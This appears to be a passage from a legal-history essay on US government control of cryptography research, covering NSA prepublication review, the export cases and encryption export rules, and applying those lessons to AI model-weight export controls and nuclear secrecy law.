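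The institute went ahead with the symposium. Faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support if the government prosecuted, but the government took no action. Inman denied that the NSA had tried to suppress the research and pointed to a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative. Whether or not he acted alone, Meyer could alarm a professional society because his reading of the rules was plausible.

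In an opinion sent on 11 May 1978 to Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that this reading, if correct, made the rules unconstitutional. The lawyers had found little guidance on whether the government could control information that private researchers produced. The closest comparison they found was the Atomic Energy Act, whose information controls nobody seemed to have challenged on First Amendment grounds.

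The lawyers concluded that the export rules imposed an unconstitutional prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists. The rules covered too much, gave officials too little guidance on when to refuse a licence, and did not require them to defend a refusal promptly in court. But the lawyers thought prepublication review might be constitutional if it had precise standards and prompt judicial review.

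The Justice Department never published the opinion. It became public in February 1980, when the House subcommittee put it in a hearing record. For almost two years, cryptographers could not read the government's own doubts about the rules.

In July 1978 a federal appeals court considered the export rules in *United States v. Edler Industries*. Edler, a California aerospace company, had helped French firms with a method of wrapping tape to make strong, heat-resistant parts. The State Department had refused it a licence because the method could be used in missiles. A jury convicted the company, which argued on appeal that the First Amendment protected the information.

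The court upheld the law by interpreting it to cover only technical data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the munitions list. If the data also had peaceful uses, the government had to prove that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient would use it for munitions. The court ordered a new trial because the jury had not applied this test.

After *Edler*, the government would have had difficulty prosecuting someone for presenting a mathematical paper to an academic audience, though a company that taught a foreign customer to build a cipher machine could still face prosecution. In 1980 the State Department announced that it did not interpret its rules to cover general mathematical work on ciphers. By then the NSA was also seeking a voluntary arrangement in which researchers would send it papers before publication.

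### Whether code is speech

*Edler* did not settle how to treat software. A published encryption program explains a method to other programmers, but someone abroad can also run it to encrypt messages.

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included printed encryption programs. The department said the book was outside its control. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same programs, and the department classified it as a munition. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington upheld the decision, reasoning that the government was restricting the disk because of what the programs could do, not because of the ideas in them. The distinction had some practical basis, since copying a program from a disk is easier than typing it in, but a competent typist could have typed in the book's programs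 in an afternoon or two.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish either one abroad, though it later dropped that requirement for the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995. The trial judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and later ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

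In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use equations, and that officials could refuse a licence under vague standards, with no firm deadline or proper court review. The dissenting judge considered source code mainly a way to control a computer. That September the court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the panel decided, so the 1999 opinion is not a binding precedent.

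Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and law. The government would let him export the printed chapter of his textbook but not the programs in electronic form. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That ruling still stands, but it left the export rules in place. The court sent the case back to the trial court and accepted that national security might justify restricting code because of what the code does.

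By then the government had given up most of its controls on encryption. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who offered strong encryption, and online commerce needed it too. President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules in 1996. In January 2000 the department let companies export most encryption products after a single technical review. Anyone could post publicly available source code after telling the government its internet address.

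These changes ended most of the government's control over encryption, but officials could still examine commercial products before export and learn where free programs were available. Requiring an e-mail was also much easier to defend in court than a system that let officials refuse permission to publish.

### What patent screening could show about AI

A secrecy order could apply to an AI invention as easily as to a cipher device. But the Patent Office screens only what people file, and the Act doesn't require inventors to report their work, as the law does for nuclear inventions. An AI company can therefore keep a training method as a trade secret and tell nobody outside the firm.

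Nobody can say with confidence how much AI research companies keep as trade secrets, because trade secrets do not have to be registered, but it is probably a large share of the most valuable work. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and design, the computing power and data used in training, and the training method, citing competition as well as safety. Other companies do publish and patent important ideas. Google obtained a patent on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, but it had already described the design in a public paper in 2017. Officials who screen patent applications are therefore most likely to see work that companies are willing to disclose anyway.

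AI companies have good commercial reasons not to file patent applications. An application normally becomes public after 18 months, and a company may be unable to detect a competitor's use of its training method. The possibility of a secrecy order is another reason, though probably a minor one. The Navy also chose not to seek a patent for Captain Russell Willson's cipher device, which it used in the First World War. A House committee later explained that a patent would have destroyed the device's usefulness by opening it to public inspection. Willson never applied for one, and Congress paid him $15,000 in 1935.

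### Export controls on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control the most advanced AI models through export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of most civilian technology, issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which created a new category, 4E091, for model weights. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model, and anyone who obtains them and has suitable computers can run the model. The law firm Steptoe described the weights rule as the first export control of its kind.

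The new category applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained that it excluded weights that anyone could download, and closed models less powerful than the best open model. Companies would need a licence or an exception to send the covered weights to any foreign country. Faegre Drinker (2025) noted that the rule also set security conditions for storing advanced models in riskier places.

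The exclusion for open models was practical, since developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It also avoided a constitutional dispute much like Bernstein's. Vagle (2026) observes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech. Programmers read source code to learn how a method works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Researchers do, though, publish weights so that others can study and build on a model. Vagle concludes that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. This is sensible, since the encryption rules ran into legal trouble partly because they lacked such protections.

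The weights rule would have required a company applying for a licence to tell officials which model it wanted to send abroad and who would receive it. But the requirement applied to exports, so a developer that kept its weights on American servers and sold access over the internet would generally not have needed a licence, however dangerous the model. The rule also relied on the computing power used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

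The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. BIS (2025) said the requirements would have burdened companies, stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. It promised a formal rescission and a replacement. In the meantime, the rule remained in the regulations, and companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General that November whether the press release announcing the change was a "rule" under the law that lets Congress review regulations.

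The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule removes category 4E091, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms, and does not replace it with a new control on weights. In December 2026, American export law therefore had no control specifically for model weights, although general restrictions on embargoed countries and blacklisted companies still applied.

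The replacement instead controls advanced chips and access to them. Exporters already needed a licence to ship such chips to companies based in China. The new rule covers Chinese companies that rent the chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit is the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a model released in 2022. Data centres that provide computing only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

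BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Holland & Knight reports a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

BIS may not have the legal power to enforce all of its new rule on remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. It had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which Congress has not passed. The Atomic Energy Commission had similar trouble in the 1960s, when it tried to regulate private nuclear data under a statute that did not clearly mention such data. The government answers that the new rule still regulates exported chips and only adds conditions on their use. That argument is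 stronger for a company shipping new chips than for a foreign data centre that bought its chips years ago and has only changed its customers.

The new rule gives the government a way to learn about AI development abroad. Exporters must obtain information about a data centre's checks on its customers, including whether companies in the restricted countries own or control those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide it, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Suppliers using the exception for American companies in the five named countries must send BIS monthly reports. A company that trains a model in Texas and keeps it there does not have to report anything under the rule.

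## The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers

By the end of 1978 the NSA had lost its two best-known secrecy orders, and government lawyers had privately concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional when applied to academic ideas. The agency still wanted to know what private researchers were about to publish, so its officials read applications for research grants and later invited authors to send in their papers.

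In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, of Stanford University, described public-key cryptography. In a traditional cipher, the sender and receiver must share a secret key before they can communicate. In a public-key system, the key that encrypts a message differs from the key that decrypts it, so a person can publish the first and keep the second secret. Strangers can then send that person secret messages without arranging anything beforehand. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised RSA, which became the best-known public-key system.

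### What the agency feared

Boak (1981), an NSA official, explained the problem to newcomers at the agency in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, lectures that the agency kept secret at the time. He recalled that the NSA had held a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States from the early 1950s until about 1970.

Boak's main fear was that American mathematicians and computer scientists would educate the foreign governments whose messages the NSA was reading. For example, a professor might publish a way to attack a type of cipher without ever having heard of the machine a foreign ministry used to produce it. The ministry's staff could read the paper and buy a better machine, and the NSA would no longer be able to read their messages. Boak thought it less likely, but possible, that a paper would reveal a weakness in America's own ciphers.

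He was less worried about companies that sold cipher equipment. Export controls already covered their products, and they had little interest in publishing detailed research on how to break codes.

American equipment also stayed in use for decades. According to Wallerstein, some government cipher machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030. The NSA often extended a machine's life by modifying it gradually, so a paper on newer designs could also help someone attack older machines.

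Admiral Inman, the NSA's director, made the agency's case in public. In October 1978 he gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director, and in January 1979 he gave a speech warning that unrestricted private work on codes threatened national security. At a House hearing in March 1980, he said none of the ideas published so far was new, because the government or its collaborators had already examined each one. His staff were more worried about what the same researchers might achieve in the next ten years.

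The House Committee on Government Operations replied that it would be virtually impossible to prove such a claim. Inman received some support in 1997, when Britain's codebreaking agency disclosed that its mathematicians had worked out public-key methods by 1974, before the Americans published theirs. But the disclosure also showed that separate groups could reach the same idea within a few years, so suppressing an American paper might not have kept the idea from other countries for long.

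Hellman argued that strong public encryption would benefit national security. In a March 1980 draft that the House committee quoted, he accepted that good ciphers for Americans would also help foreign governments. But he thought that only developing countries still lacked secure equipment, and that they would soon have it because electronics were cheap and other countries had the necessary experts. He cited an estimate by David Kahn, the historian of codebreaking, that the NSA could read only 4 per cent of the messages it intercepted, and said this share seemed to be falling quickly.

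Hellman argued that the large harm from weak ciphers outweighed this small benefit. The United States was the world's most computerised country and was moving to electronic mail and electronic payments, which spies and criminals could intercept. Weak encryption would therefore hurt it more than any other country and help the Soviet Union most.

Hellman was probably right about the growing importance of civilian encryption. His use of the 4 per cent figure is less convincing, because it was an outsider's estimate and a small share of intercepted messages could include very valuable ones. He was also mainly defending strong ciphers, whereas Boak was particularly worried about papers on breaking them. Those papers are useful to the public too, since a bank needs to know which ciphers to avoid, but they are more likely to deprive the NSA of a source of intelligence.

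Boak partly agreed with Hellman. He told his colleagues that most military voice communications, and almost all civilian agency voice communications, were still unprotected. Cheap commercial equipment might leave the government better off even if it was less secure than the NSA's own.

The agency had few legal powers over private research. Inman had told *Science* he would like authority similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's, and in his 1979 speech he called the government's legal resources "sparse". Boak described the agency's attempts to compare cryptography with nuclear weapons as half-hearted. The public did not see codes as comparably dangerous, and the Atomic Energy Act had not stopped academics from publishing work on how to build an atomic bomb.

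Boak saw research funding as another source of influence, since the government paid for most serious unclassified work on cryptography. He admitted that the agency had not used this "wedge" very forcefully. Many of the officials who awarded the grants came from universities and sympathised with researchers.

### Reading grant applications

Grant applications describe research before it is done, so an agency that reads them can learn about a project long before there is a paper to publish. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds much of the basic research in American universities, was the obvious place for the NSA to look.

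In June 1975 a researcher who had an NSF grant and worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography research. Weingarten held up new grants in the field and asked the NSF's lawyers whether this was true. They answered within a week that they could find no such law and that the NSA's legal office did not know of one. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes the episode as an attempt by the NSA to stop the grants. Weingarten's memorandum does not establish this, because it records only what the researcher told him.

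On 20 April 1977 two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and Boak, visited Weingarten. According to Weingarten's notes, they suggested early in the meeting that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over all cryptographic work. He replied that the foundation's lawyers had already checked and found no directive that covered research. The visitors dropped the subject, except for a later remark that they would have to get a law passed.

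Weingarten agreed to send the NSA applications on cryptography for review, but refused what he called "secret reviews", in which the agency would tell him not to support a project without giving a reason. The foundation rejected applications only for scientific reasons that it recorded in full.

The two agencies soon disagreed about what they had decided. In May, Corry thanked the foundation for its willingness to cooperate in "considering the security implications of grant applications". John Pasta, who headed Weingarten's division, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this and did not feel qualified to judge security. In November he wrote to Corry to clarify that the foundation would try to send the NSA applications that dealt explicitly with cryptology, and would treat any comments as an ordinary scientific review. Applicants could ask for a verbatim, unsigned copy of the comments.

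Pasta's terms gave the NSA early information about research but no veto. They also discouraged the agency from basing objections on secrets, because the applicant could read whatever it wrote. Pierce claims that the NSA had "acquired control" of the foundation's cryptology grants, but the 1977 letters do not show this. A Senate committee that examined the matter in 1978 found that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to refuse any grants.

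In September 1978 Richard Atkinson, the foundation's director, suggested that the NSA start making its own unclassified grants to universities, worth perhaps $2 million to $3 million. He expected the foundation would then pay for less of this research. Inman called the idea "most attractive" and described it as a proposal that his agency "assume responsibility for much of that work". Atkinson wrote again in December to ask about progress, but nothing had come of the idea by the summer of 1980.

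### The Adleman and Rivest proposals

In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about new applications from Adleman and Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had concluded that open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security. The agency proposed that both men contact it directly about funding.

Adleman learned of this on 14 August, when an NSF official told him by phone that the foundation would not fund parts of his project. The official would say only that it was an "interagency matter". The next day Inman called to say that the NSA wanted to fund the work. Adleman refused. He had not applied to the NSA, and he worried that the agency might classify his results and cut off his funding if he objected. He called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies".

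Inman told *Science* a milder version, that his agency was ready to begin funding research and these two applications looked like good ones to start with. The two accounts are compatible, since he may have wanted to fund the research because he thought it was sensitive. But a researcher who heard only the public explanation would not have known that the NSA had already judged his future results too dangerous to publish.

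Rivest thought that the NSA was extending its interest from codes into basic computer science. Adleman studied what makes some calculations hard and others easy. This is one of the central subjects in the theory of computing, and it is directly relevant to codes because a public-key cipher depends on a calculation that is easy for the person who has the key and very hard for anyone else.

The foundation announced a compromise in November 1980 and approved Adleman's grant on 9 December. It would continue to support cryptography, but with new conditions on the grant. Adleman had to tell the foundation immediately about any results that might require classification, let it review them before he published, and wait up to 60 days for a decision. If officials classified the results, he had to help them secure all his notes and related papers.

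This clause gave the government a more formal power to delay a paper than it had under Pasta's arrangement. But it applied only to work the foundation funded, and it relied on researchers to recognise results that might need to be secret, which was hard to do without knowing what the NSA could break.

The legal basis for the clause was also uncertain. The foundation relied on a rule in President Carter's 1978 order for referring possibly secret work to an agency that can classify it. That rule, an earlier version of today's, covered only "an employee or contractor", and it is not obvious that a professor with a research grant is either. The order's protection for basic research also counted against the clause. The House committee recommended deleting or rewriting the referral rule. In April 1982 President Reagan instead extended it by adding the words "licensee, or grantee".

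When the foundation considered funding Rivest, MIT objected to the wording of Adleman's grant. The university considered the clause contrary to its policy, and unnecessary because it already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The university and the foundation negotiated different wording, and Rivest received his grant on 25 September 1981. MIT's practice gave the agency early copies of papers but no right to delay them. The Public Cryptography Study Group had by then recommended a similar arrangement for all cryptographers.

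### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The study group grew out of Inman's call for talks with academics and the protests over the secrecy order on George Davida's cipher device. In May 1979, participants at a meeting held by the American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, recommended forming the group. The NSF funded it. The group's nine members first met on 31 March 1980. They included Davida, representatives of the main mathematical and computing societies, and Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel. The chairman, Werner Baum, had protested against the secrecy order when he was chancellor at Milwaukee.

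The NSA did not show the group evidence that publication had caused harm. Because the facts were secret, Schwartz suggested that the members accept on faith that public cryptography could sometimes endanger the country. None of the outside members had sought or received a security clearance. On 29 May they voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint on publication, but did not decide whether to recommend one.

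There were good reasons to be wary of trusting officials on this point. Inman told Congress that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which American publications led to the loss of vital information, but he could not describe them in public. The House Committee on Government Operations recalled an example from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. The government told an appeals judge that publishing one decoded North Vietnamese message would cost American lives, and a courier brought him the NSA director's copy in a briefcase shackled to his wrist. George Wilson, a reporter for *The Washington Post*, then found the same message in the published record of a 1968 Senate hearing.

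Boak also told his NSA colleagues that people who wanted to classify things were capable of "asserting irreparable harm where little or none exists in the real world". His example was the agency's past insistence on patent secrecy for trivial devices. The study group's members could not read his lectures, so they had to decide how much to rely on the agency's word without this candid inside opinion.

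Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia* who observed the May meeting, complained instead that few of the members knew anything about cryptology, and compared them to biologists asked to assess research in physics. Some were current or former NSA consultants, and he considered them hardly impartial.

The group first considered requiring authors to submit every paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined it, before publication. The agency also outlined possible legislation that would cover information "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security". Pierce observes that this could have included a very large amount of work, and that publishing without a licence would have been a crime.

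The members rejected a compulsory system because they did not think they had been able to assess the need for secrecy, and because they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary one. Inman had similarly told Congress that controls on ideas would not work unless the researchers agreed to them.

Under a draft from October 1980, review was still only "largely" voluntary. Authors could choose whether to submit a paper, but if they and the NSA disagreed about it, a committee would advise the agency's director on whether the government should try to stop publication. In the final version, authors and publishers did not have to comply with any request.

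### How the 1981 procedure worked

In 1981, the group recommended a trial procedure. The NSA would consult the technical societies, decide which areas of research it wanted to see, and invite authors in those areas to submit their manuscripts.

An author who accepted the invitation would send the manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. Journals usually take months to review a paper, so she would lose little time if the agency read it promptly. But the journal's referees would also have copies, and authors often send drafts to colleagues. By the time the NSA objected, it might have to persuade several people to keep quiet.

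The agency would then return the manuscript with requests for any changes, deletions or delays, which it would explain "to the extent feasible". In practice, this allowed the NSA to withhold its reasons when they were secret, which Weingarten had refused to accept in 1977. But an author could ignore an unexplained request, whereas a grant applicant would have lost her funding.

An author who disagreed could ask a committee of five to review the manuscript. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the President's science adviser the other three. The October draft had specified that all five would hold security clearances and that the adviser's three would come from outside the government. Such a committee could hear the agency's secret reasons and tell the author whether they were convincing without revealing them. That might reassure an author who did not trust the NSA, but researchers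 had no part in choosing the members.

Even if the committee sided with the agency, the author could still publish. The procedure therefore let the NSA see the work of authors who chose to take part, but gave it no power over them beyond persuasion. In April 1982 the NSA's new director wrote to the American Mathematical Society to explain how the agency would run the system.

### Davida's dissent and the House committee's warnings

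Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the recommendation. He wrote a minority report opposing any restraints on private research in cryptography.

One of Davida's objections was that nobody could reliably separate basic research from directly applicable knowledge. He had told Congress in March 1980 that in computer science there was often little difference between the two. With a microprocessor and a suitable programming language, an engineer could turn an almost abstract idea into a working machine overnight. A rule that protected theory and restricted applications would therefore leave the status of much of the field's research unclear. The NSA's concern about Adleman's research on hard and easy calculations suggests that Davida was right.

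Davida also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. Once researchers agreed to submit their papers, officials could cite the agreement as evidence that the papers needed review. If researchers then ignored the system, officials could argue that voluntary methods had failed. Pierce reports that the NSA did threaten to enforce restrictive laws when many cryptographers failed to cooperate. But Congress never enacted the compulsory system he feared.

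The House Committee on Government Operations issued its report in December 1980, before the study group had finished. The committee welcomed the talks but warned that the outside members did not have the facts they needed. In mid-September the NSA had still not given them the Justice Department's 1978 opinion on the export rules, an opinion Inman disagreed with. Pierce notes that the group learned of the opinion during its meetings.

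The committee also warned that if Congress waited, regulations or agreements might in effect make cryptography "born classified", like nuclear weapons information. It had found no law that gave the NSA authority over private research in the field. The committee wrote that any agreement would be "no deal at all" unless it protected the researchers' rights to free speech and due process.

The committee's advice to the NSA was more practical. Authors were already submitting manuscripts for comment, and the agency too often told them that it would prefer them not to publish but could not explain why. The committee thought the agency would lose their goodwill if it treated every paper as a threat, and wanted it to drop its policy of "the less published in public cryptography, the better".

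### The first 46 papers

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the procedure. It judged that only two had implications for national security. Wallerstein reports that the agency and the authors resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction.

About 96 per cent of the papers passed without a security problem, which suggests that the agency did not object to everything it read, as some researchers had feared it would. The figures also show that a fair number of authors were willing to take part. Wallerstein describes cryptography as a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. If the 46 papers came from about a year's work, the NSA may have seen around half of the field's output, but the share would be smaller if they came from a longer period.

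The count does not include papers that researchers chose not to submit. Those who expected trouble had the most reason to hold their papers back, so the proportion of sensitive work may have been higher among them. It is also unclear how the two difficult cases ended. The authors may have removed a paragraph, delayed publication or convinced the NSA that it was mistaken. Records of the review also would not show whether authors had left something out before submitting or chosen a less sensitive subject.

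The NSA would probably have received some of the 46 papers without the review, so the total overstates the review's contribution. MIT had been sending its results to the agency before the procedure began, and Inman told Congress in March 1980 that academics kept his staff well informed.

The NSA was not entirely satisfied with the arrangement. It disliked the precedent and thought that simultaneous submission to a journal was risky. It worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, might get past the system and do serious damage. It expected this risk to grow as businesses took more interest in encryption and more researchers entered the field.

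A voluntary system is poorly suited to catching such a paper. A researcher who makes a breakthrough has a strong reason to publish before someone else makes the same discovery, and may not recognise its importance to intelligence. Even if she submits the paper to the NSA, her colleagues and the journal's referees may already be discussing it. Review might still give the NSA a few weeks' notice, which could be enough to warn the people responsible for American ciphers. It would do much less to protect a foreign source of intelligence, because the NSA could not stop the foreign government from reading the paper.

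### Merkle's paper and the decline of review

In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, a pioneer of public-key cryptography who then worked for Xerox. The paper described two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, that ran quickly as software on ordinary computers. It also described Snefru, a method for producing a short fingerprint of a message that would reveal any change to the message.

Xerox sent the paper to the NSA before publication. The agency asked the company not to publish, citing national security, and Xerox reportedly agreed. As a large government contractor, it had more reason than an independent academic to avoid a dispute. But other people already had copies, and one reached John Gilmore, a programmer and critic of government secrecy, who posted it on the internet that July. Merkle presented the work at a cryptography conference the following year.

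The NSA had seen the paper in time and persuaded the author's employer to withhold it, but the paper still became public. Gilmore had made no agreement with the agency, and within hours of his posting the text, readers in many countries could copy it. The government had similarly lost its case against *The Progressive* in 1979 because a newspaper it was not watching printed Hansen's letter.

The NSA did not explain its objection in public, so it is hard to tell how much harm the publication did. But it did let other researchers test the ciphers. In 1991 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, published an attack on a version of Khafre.

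Differential cryptanalysis was close to the kind of breakthrough that the NSA had feared. It compares how small differences between messages affect their encrypted forms, and it works against many ciphers. Don Coppersmith, an IBM cryptographer, disclosed in 1994 that his company had known of the method by 1974 and had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. The secret lasted about 16 years, until two researchers in Israel published the method. The NSA's voluntary review was for American authors, so no one could have expected it to stop them.

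Prepublication review seems to have faded without a formal decision to end it. Cryptography became an international field with its own association and regular conferences in America and Europe, and the internet let authors distribute drafts before any agency could read them. In the 1990s, the government's main disputes over encryption were about exports and its attempts to promote ciphers that officials could unlock.

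The National Research Council's *Other Dimensions of National Cryptography Policy* (1996) opens by listing the ways the government influenced cryptography, including standards, purchasing, research funding and informal persuasion, but does not list prepublication review. The council described the NSA as the main supporter of research in the field, but noted that the spread of results from outside the agency was much harder to control than the spread of results from its own laboratories. It named open research as one of the most important causes of policymakers' dilemma.

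### Whether the review failed

Pierce concluded in 1984 that the review had failed. He relied largely on James Bamford's 1982 book about the NSA, *The Puzzle Palace*, which reported that the researchers the study group had hoped to attract had "all but officially ignored" the proposal. Pierce also cited objections from academics, including a scientist who turned down an NSF grant because he feared that the NSA would control his work. He wanted Congress to create a limited system of compulsory review.

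The figure of 46 papers is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost everyone ignored the proposal. Bamford was writing when the procedure was new, and Wallerstein's count may include papers that arrived after Bamford finished. Pierce is more convincing if the system is judged by whether the NSA could rely on seeing every important paper. The agency wanted uniform review, which the system could not provide because authors could ignore it.

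The procedure also arguably built trust with little burden. It needed no new law or court orders. Authors kept the right to publish, and most learned that the agency had no objection. Relations had improved considerably in the four years since the secrecy order on Davida. Boak had expected the outcome to depend more on the goodwill of influential academics than on legal or financial pressure, and he thought the agency would learn something even from talking to opponents.

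But some researchers may have cooperated out of caution. In the early 1980s the export rules still applied to technical data on ciphers, and a researcher who sent a paper to the NSA and heard no objection had less reason to fear prosecution. It is therefore hard to say how many would have taken part if the government could not have punished them.

Earlier attempts at voluntary censorship had mixed results. Pierce recounts that a First World War scheme for the press largely failed because other publications printed what participants withheld. In the Second World War, compliance was generally good after the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code listing the types of military information to leave out. Editors could follow it because they knew what the government wanted to protect.

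The NSA could not easily give cryptographers such a code. Boak explained that the agency would not reveal whether it could break the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher the government had published in 1977 for civilian use, because opponents would learn something about the limits of American codebreaking from either answer. A precise list of results that authors should not publish would have carried the same risk, since foreign governments could read it and work out which of their ciphers to replace.

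## How nuclear secrecy law already applies to AI models

Officials may not need a new law to apply the Atomic Energy Act to AI. If a chatbot correctly explains how to design a hydrogen bomb, its answer may be Restricted Data, as Judge Warren found parts of Morland's article to be in 1979. The NSA had no comparable statute to rely on when it asked cryptographers to hold back their work.

Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that nuclear secrecy law already applies to AI models. They rely on the born secret doctrine and the injunction against *The Progressive*. They argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data even if every fact in its answer is public. They add that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine a suspect model's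 outputs. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) also treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, but for future limits on AI research.

Zhang and Henderson extend the argument to model weights. If a developer lets anyone download a model, and users can retrieve nuclear secrets from it, the weights might be secret from the moment training put the information in them. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and can filter the answers, they think perhaps only the answers would be secret.

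### Repeating, combining and deriving secrets

The argument is easiest to accept when a model repeats a secret document from its training data. Developers train models on huge collections of text from the internet, which may include leaked papers or reports that officials released by mistake, like those on the library shelves at Los Alamos in 1979. Models sometimes memorise their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model, to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word. A secret passage is still secret when a model copies it, so the government would only have to show that the original was Restricted Data and that nobody with authority had declassified it.

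A model can also combine public facts, as the government complained Morland's article did. But Morland spent months deciding which of several possible designs was right, and that choice was much of what the government wanted to protect. A model may produce a different design each time someone asks. A user with no expertise cannot tell which one is correct, so one right answer among ten wrong ones reveals much less than Morland's article did. The comparison with *The Progressive* works best for a model that reliably gives the correct answer.

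Finally, a model might work out an unpublished result by its own reasoning, perhaps with physics software. People have done this. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a fission bomb using only public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory thought credible.

On the Energy Department's reading of the Act, a result that a model derives is also Restricted Data. The duty to report inventions is harder to apply to AI because it falls on a person who makes an invention or discovery. If an AI system finds a weapon principle and no employee reads the output, it is doubtful that any person has discovered anything. Zhang and Henderson want government tests to cover systems that can do scientific research on their own, partly because it is unclear when such a system's synthesis of information would become secret.

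Someone who reads the answer usually cannot tell whether the model reproduced it from training data, assembled it from pieces or derived it. The difference matters more to a developer trying to prevent such answers, because finding and deleting secret documents in the training data will not stop a capable model from deriving the same result from textbooks.

### Who communicates when a model answers

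The Act punishes a person who communicates, transmits or discloses Restricted Data. A model is not a person under the Act, so a prosecutor has to find a human being or a company that did one of those things. When a company runs a chatbot on its own servers, it is the obvious candidate, because it sends the answer to the customer. The company could reply that the user chose the question and no employee saw the answer, whereas a magazine editor has normally read what he prints. The government probably has the better argument on whether the company communicated the data, because a company that sends text automatically still sends it. The company's stronger defence is that it did not know what the text contained.

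When a user runs a downloaded model on her own computer, nobody sends her the answer, and the developer may never learn that she ran it. The developer's only communication was the release of the weights. To use the Atomic Energy Act against an open release, the government would therefore have to show that the weights were Restricted Data or contained it.

### What the developer had reason to believe

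The developer must also have intended harm, or had reason to believe that someone would use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson read Warren as having almost assumed this once the government showed that the information could do harm. They think a court could treat an AI developer the same way, especially one that had predicted the danger. Their example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had warned that frontier models might pose real nuclear, chemical and biological risks within two or three years. In October 2024 it wrote that it was now "substantially closer to such risks".

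That argument infers too much about a particular disclosure from a general prediction. The statute concerns the use of "such data", meaning the data that the defendant disclosed. A company can expect some future model to be dangerous without knowing that its present model has given a weapon secret to someone who will use it. On Zhang and Henderson's reading, a developer would also be legally safer if it ran no tests and published no warnings.

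If the Energy Department told a company that its chatbot was giving out correct weapon designs, and the company left it running, the company could hardly claim ignorance the next time it happened. The Act is therefore weak against a first disclosure but much stronger once the government has tested the model. A cautious lawyer might see this as a reason to avoid government testing, although a company that fixes the problems testers find would be hard to prosecute.

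### Whether weights are data

The Act's wording is broad enough to make the claim about weights plausible. The criminal provision covers information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data", along with documents, sketches and other items. The list includes the word "model", though in 1954 that meant a physical one. If a simple question is enough to extract a secret design from a file of numbers, it would be odd to treat the file as harmless because nobody can read the numbers directly, since the same is true of a digital photograph.

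The claim becomes weaker the more reasoning the model needs to produce a design. If a model needs hours of reasoning to calculate a design, its weights may contain only general physics and skill in applying it. The Act does not make a gifted physicist's education secret, even though she has the same knowledge and skill.

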